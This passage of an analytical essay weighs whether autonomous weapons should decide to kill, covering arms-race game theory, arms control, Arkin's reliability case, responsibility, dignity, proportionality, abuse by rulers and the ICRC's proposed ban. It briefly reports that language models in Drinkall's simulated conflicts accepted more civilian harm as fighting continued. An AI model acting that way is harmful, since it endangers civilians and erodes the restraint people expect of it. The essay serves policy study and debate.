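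This risk differs from country to country. Ukraine fights mostly on or near its own territory, which it may lose if it loses the war. Because the United States fights far from home, it depends on other governments' airfields. If one of its autonomous weapons killed a family near an allied base, the harm to the United States could outweigh all the military benefit the weapon had provided.

Rushing to remove human approval also makes accidents harder to stop. Nobody can call back a drone that has no link to an operator, even if a ceasefire begins or an analyst discovers that the target is a school. If both sides use such weapons, each may have to respond to an attack that the other did not intend and cannot halt.

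Some argue that a country must field these weapons because its rivals will. The invented scores below illustrate that argument, and a higher score is better for country A.

| | Country B tests first | Country B fields now |
|---|---|---|
| Country A tests first | 3 | 1 |
| Country A fields now | 4 | 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by fielding its weapon now than by testing it first. If B reasons the same way, both field untested weapons and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each by testing first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a race can lower standards on all sides without making any side safer.

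Now suppose that friendly fire, wrongful attacks and lost allies take two points from whoever fields an untested weapon. A's scores for fielding fall to 2 and 0, and testing first becomes the better choice whatever B does. In this example, any penalty above one point changes the answer. People who want to move faster are in effect assuming the penalty is small. Gallego asked the Pentagon how it was weighing rapid adoption against these dangers, and no public answer has appeared.

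### The researchers' case for arms control

Fedorov told the New York Times that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that have them will be protected, according to razomua.media. Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at a US government laboratory, also compare military AI to nuclear weapons, but conclude that it needs limits. During the Cold War, each side kept building weapons that made the other less secure, until both accepted limits on the most dangerous ones. They argue that military AI is following a similar course and that AI researchers should help design the limits.

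Nuclear treaties worked partly because inspectors could check compliance. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike from the outside, and a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that no equivalent inspection exists for AI. Researchers cannot yet examine a neural network and prove to a suspicious rival what it will do. Private companies also lead AI development, and the technology may change before diplomats finish negotiating.

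Inspectors could check drones like those in Zaporizhzhia for an antenna or a fibre-optic cable. A drone with neither cannot receive approval after launch, but a drone with one of these links may still attack without approval. A ban on attack drones with no link would therefore be fairly easy to check, unlike a rule that a human must approve each target.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for a treaty, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. In the meantime, they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits. For example, two rivals could tell each other how they test autonomous weapons, or report accidents quickly so that neither mistakes one for an attack. Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that calls for a ban on using autonomous weapons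 independently of humans.

Such measures would do little to restrain Russia while it is fighting Ukraine. They have a better chance of working between the United States and China, which are not at war and would both suffer from an accidental one. Openness alone would not end the prisoner's dilemma above, because A gains by fielding now even if it can see B testing. It could help if each country promised to test before fielding for as long as the other did, because each could then see a breach and respond. A country that gained enough from a short head start would still be tempted to cheat.

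### Autonomy for defence only

A country could also respond to wartime pressure by automating only the tasks where that pressure is greatest and the danger to people is smallest. Shooting down drones is the obvious example. The target has no one aboard, the defender may have only seconds to respond, and Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, so its interceptors encounter few civilian aircraft. AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones by June 2026, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026).

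Many interceptors still need a human to approve the target. The operator of Ukraine's LITAVR confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and the drone then flies to it on its own. Relying on communications leaves interceptors vulnerable to outages. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported that disruptions to Starlink in October threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. Letting an interceptor finish an attack without the link, or choose among incoming drones when there are too many for the crew, would meet a current need.

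"Defence" can be interpreted broadly, though. An army could describe an attack on the crew that launches the drones as defensive, and engineers could move the same guidance module from an interceptor to an attack drone. A rule would be harder to evade if it specified the target and the area, like the limits suggested earlier for a naval interceptor. The area matters even when the software identifies every drone correctly, because falling wreckage can kill people.

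This option would not help an army that wants to hunt lorries or soldiers beyond the reach of its radios. A country close to defeat might reasonably accept more risk there, and Directive 3000.09 already lets American officials waive the senior reviews when the military need is urgent. But urgency does not make a weapon better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Ukraine has stronger reasons to hurry than the United States, yet DroneXL reported in October 2025 that Ukraine deliberately kept humans choosing the targets for its long-range drones, because the drones spend hours over areas where civilians live.

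## Could reliability alone justify letting a machine decide to kill?

Reliability alone comes close to justifying an autonomous weapon that shoots down uncrewed drones over empty sea, but it does not justify one that targets people. Better test results would not settle who is responsible for a wrongful death, whether a machine may decide to kill a person at all, or how many people a government should need before it can use force.

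### The case for a more lawful machine

The best-known moral case for autonomous weapons comes from Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article from 2010. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army paid for part of his research. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Wars will continue, and some soldiers will break the laws of war however well armies train them.
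2. Engineers will eventually be able to build machines that obey those laws better than soldiers do.
3. Using such machines would therefore kill fewer civilians.
4. If so, armed forces should use them, even if the machines still make mistakes.

In a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin suggests there may even be a moral duty to use autonomous weapons. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided bombs.

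Arkin's evidence for the first step includes a 2006 US Army survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, which included hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. But these figures mostly describe troops who meet civilians face to face, and an autonomous drone would more often replace a pilot or an artillery crew. A calmer attacker would not have helped at Minab either, if the reports are right that the strike followed from an outdated record.

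For the second step, Arkin points out that a machine has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, or even let the enemy shoot first. It also need not feel anger or want revenge. But an army has to choose this caution. An army that waits loses drones and lets targets escape, so a commander who wants more hits could have the software fire sooner. A lack of emotion doesn't guarantee restraint either. In Drinkall's simulated conflicts, language models accepted more civilian harm as the fighting went on.

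The argument from reliability would succeed if a machine obeyed the law better than soldiers on the same mission and performed the mission at least as well. Arkin (2015) expects machines to meet this standard only in narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone. He would use them alongside soldiers in wars between states, and humans would be able to override them. He would keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. He supports a moratorium until research shows whether machines can meet this standard, and would accept a ban if they could not reduce civilian casualties.

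An autonomous weapon should be compared with soldiers who have the same software to warn them or block a shot, not with unaided soldiers. Arkin himself suggests advisory systems for troops. If a human and a machine had to agree before anyone fired, they might kill fewer civilians than either would alone. Arkin's argument therefore supports giving the machine a veto first. It supports letting the machine fire alone only when jamming or lack of time keeps a human from taking part and holding fire would lead to more deaths than firing.

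### Who answers for a wrongful death?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should stand trial if an aircraft run by advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. To accept less, he argues, is to treat the enemy like vermin. He considers three candidates:

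- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
- **The commander.** Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer takes the blame for someone else's choice.
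- **The machine.** Punishment requires something that can suffer, and we have no reason to think that a weapon can.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to bear the blame.

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) uses the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and so is giving an incompetent machine the decision to kill.

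Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for ordinary failures as engineers do for a bridge. Public authorities set a required level of reliability, engineers build to it, and users stay within the posted limits. If the bridge collapses because a lorry driver ignored the weight limit, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame. Similarly, a properly built and used weapon could kill a civilian without anyone being at fault.

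Simpson and Müller accept those blameless deaths provided that civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that the risk is as low as technology allows. They use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show that fewer deaths overall are not enough. Suppose 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that about 40 will die.

| Policy | Effect on each person's risk | Expected deaths |
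|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Halved for everyone | 20 |
| Unequal protection | Cut to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raised fivefold for the other million | 11 |

The second policy saves more lives, but Simpson and Müller consider it objectionable because it endangers some people for the benefit of others. Similarly, if a weapon halved civilian deaths across a country but often mistook one region's farm vehicles for launchers, people in that region could fairly object. Testers would therefore have to show that the risk falls for each group of civilians, not just on average.

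This reply to Sparrow works well for today's recognition software, which does not choose its own goals. Sparrow himself accepts that existing autonomous weapons are still much like artillery. But the reply works less well in practice, because it depends on a public authority setting the required reliability, and no government appears to have published such a figure.

### Command responsibility

Officers have two kinds of legal responsibility. They are responsible for attacks they order, so an officer who launches a drone knowing that it mistakes buses for troop carriers has no excuse. Commanders are also responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out this second kind, called command responsibility.

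The second kind fits a machine badly, because a machine does not plan crimes and nobody can punish it. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, also doubted that commanders would understand the programming well enough to be criminally liable (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013). He suggested assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, recording what it does, and reviewing the footage after every lethal use.

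The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it. That person must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon could carry out would be lawful. This rule gives investigators someone to question, but it is fair to that person only if the weapon is predictable and tightly limited.

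Keeping a human in the loop does not by itself settle who is responsible. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI. The officer did not build the model and cannot fully audit it, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give an opinion. According to the article, published Australian doctrine sets no standard for this decision. The article proposes a second approver for riskier strikes and a record of the model, its confidence score and the checks made. Without measures like these, an army could blame the officer for an error that nobody in that position could have caught.

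### Is death by machine an indignity?

Heyns raises a different objection that greater accuracy could not answer. He asks whether it would be "inherently wrong" to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, enemy fighters as well as civilians, even if they saved lives on average. He thinks a human should deliberate over each decision to kill and bear its moral weight, which a machine cannot do. Human Rights Watch adds that these weapons would dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points.

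In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Asaro (2012) turns the moral claim into a legal one. As Heyns summarises it, Asaro argues that the law of war implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. On this view, a killing decided by a machine is arbitrary and violates the victim's right to life, even if the target was lawful.

The usual reply is that killing with accepted weapons is no more respectful. A bomber crew may never see the people below, and a mine does not deliberate. *Robots and Respect* (2016) calls the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Heyns can answer that machines' lack of morality was among the reasons states banned landmines, but the 1997 treaty covers only mines designed to be set off by people, so mines meant for vehicles remain legal even though they kill the people inside.

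Some critics of autonomous weapons concede part of this. In *Robots and respect*, the article that prompted that reply, Sparrow writes that the strongest form of the objection depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a commander's means of killing, he argues, what counts as respect is largely a matter of convention. He still thinks the objection is enough to justify a ban. Sharkey (2018) notes that other weapons compromise dignity too, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

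The difference between a bomb and an autonomous drone seems to be one of degree. An officer who bombs a barracks has decided that the people in that building may die, while one who sends a drone to hunt fighters across a town has decided almost nothing about any particular person. The objection to letting a machine decide to kill is therefore strongest for the drone, and it hardly applies to an interceptor whose targets have nobody aboard.

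Heyns also worries that mercy would be lost if machines made the decision. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. Arkin cites a wartime study by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, in which only 15% of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions. Other historians have disputed Marshall's figures, but the figures illustrate a gap in Arkin's argument. A machine that shot every lawful target and no one else would have a perfect legal record but could still kill many more people than soldiers would.

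### A judgement that no error rate measures

Testers can count how often software mistakes a bus for a tank, but they have no agreed correct answers for how many civilian deaths destroying a tank would justify. Lawyers judge whether such harm is proportionate by asking what a reasonable commander, using common sense and good faith, would have done.

The expected civilian harm and the military advantage also change over time. Destroying a radar at two o'clock may save a squadron of bombers that is about to fly past. By three o'clock the bombers have gone, and destroying the same radar achieves much less. If a family has meanwhile stopped beside it, a strike that would have been lawful an hour earlier may now be unlawful.

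A human can still make the judgement in advance if the possible outcomes are few enough. Heyns reports that some experts would leave proportionality to commanders and let the machine handle other tasks. For the radar, a commander could proceed like this:

1. Choose an area of empty desert and a period of 30 minutes before the bombers pass.
2. Estimate the greatest civilian harm that any strike there could cause.
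3. Estimate the least military advantage that destroying any radar there could bring.
4. Activate the weapon only if that harm would not be excessive for that advantage.

If the worst combination is acceptable, so are all the others. The commander can also forbid the weapon to fire when it detects anyone within a set distance. The commander then judges the value of a strike, and the machine only has to detect people. Testers can measure how reliably it does that.

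This fails in a town, where the same fighter may be alone one minute and on a crowded staircase the next. A limit strict enough for the worst case would stop nearly every attack, and a looser one would allow some strikes that no reasonable commander would approve. If several drones attack radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC does allow the commander to count what each strike contributes to the whole operation. But the commander has to justify separate strikes one by one, even if they happen during the same flight.

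### Weapons that never refuse an order

A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, but a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors and helped rescue them. Heyns warns that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorise their own people. He cites the observation that robots do not question their commanders or "stage coups d'état".

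Autonomy also reduces the number of people who have to agree to an attack. By CSIS's count, 1,000 small attack drones now need at least 3,000 people. If software did most of those people's work, a few dozen might be enough. Better reliability increases the danger, because a weapon that does exactly what its controller wants is more useful to a controller who wants to commit a crime.

Amodei has touched on this danger but has not made addressing it a condition for lifting Anthropic's exclusion. In his February statement, he wrote that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the "critical judgment" of professional troops. That could include refusing an unlawful order, but he did not say so, and the rest of the passage is about reliability and guardrails. His January essay, which warns about totalitarianism, comes closer. He does not say in either piece who would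 have to consent before someone could use a fleet of such weapons.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly say that soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. Most of the troops at My Lai did not intervene, and many of the Americans surveyed in Iraq would not commit to reporting a killing. A machine could be built to reject unlawful orders every time, although Arkin notes that armed forces may be reluctant to allow it. But whoever controls the software can remove the refusal from every copy at once, while a government cannot so easily change the conscience of a whole army.

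Several safeguards would help:

- A law could forbid the use of autonomous weapons against the country's own population.
- Activation could require officers from two separate chains of command, with a cap on how many weapons they can release and for how long.
- The legislature could approve each type of weapon for a fixed period, as S. 4656 would require in the United States.
- A body outside the armed forces could hold the activation records and approve any change to the software's limits.

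These measures would make secret or hasty abuse much harder. They would do less against a government that already controls the legislature and the courts. Such a government could also replace two officers far more easily than several thousand soldiers.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants the treaty to ban any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people directly, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire.

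It would allow other autonomous weapons under four kinds of restriction:

- **Targets.** They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, tanks and radars. A lorry that soldiers have borrowed would not qualify, because fleeing civilians may be driving the same model.
- **Scale.** The treaty would limit how long they operate, over what area and how many strikes they make.
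- **Place.** They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Control.** A human would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off. Where that was impossible, they would need a way to destroy or disable themselves.

A Phalanx gun on a warship at sea would probably comply, and so would a Harpy attacking military radars over empty desert. The drone that targets fighters in a town would be illegal no matter how accurate it became. The paper does not cover decision-support systems, so an officer could still approve a strike on a person selected by software.

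The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. Engineers often cannot explain a neural network's choices, even when thousands of trials show that it is nearly always right. The ICRC says that the behavior of some complex swarms can be predicted only as probabilities, and doubts that a commander could direct them as the law requires. But commanders also rely on probabilities when they fire artillery. If the treaty required an explanation for each choice, it could outlaw the naval interceptor described earlier, which is one of the strongest cases for autonomy. If good test statistics were enough, whether a weapon was banned would depend on how well it had been tested.

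The ICRC argues that bans work best when states adopt them before armies use the weapons. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had fielded them. They first tried restricting mines, in 1980 and 1996. Most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but some military powers still refuse to give them up. The ICRC says its proposed ban fits present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects. That may not last if, as a Ukrainian official says, Russian software can already pick out soldiers.

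### Which objections could evidence answer?

Each of the four objections involves some questions that tests could answer, others that laws and procedures could answer, and a moral or political choice.

| Objection | More evidence could show | Institutions could decide | Neither could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Whether failures are rare and predictable enough for a commander to accept the risk knowingly | Who answers for each kind of failure, and who compensates the family | Whether deaths for which nobody is to blame are acceptable |
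| Dignity | Very little | How much a human must decide about the target before activation | Whether a machine may decide to kill a person |
| Proportionality | Whether the weapon detects bystanders and obeys its limits | Who sets those limits, and who reviews them | How much civilian harm a target is worth |
| Concentration of force | Whether the locks and records resist tampering | How many people must consent, and from which bodies | Whether a future government will respect the safeguards |

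Institutions could do more to answer the objection about responsibility than any other. They could start now, since rules for assigning responsibility would also help after a strike that a human approved. The objection about dignity is the one they could do least to answer. Someone who thinks that no machine should decide to kill a person has no reason to change their mind when the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

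Officials can make the choices in the last column without realizing it. For example, if they permit one wrongful attack in 1,000 and expect 20,000 attacks, they have accepted about 20 wrongful attacks, some of which will be nobody's fault. Testers can tell them whether a weapon meets that limit, but an elected government should decide whether the limit is acceptable.
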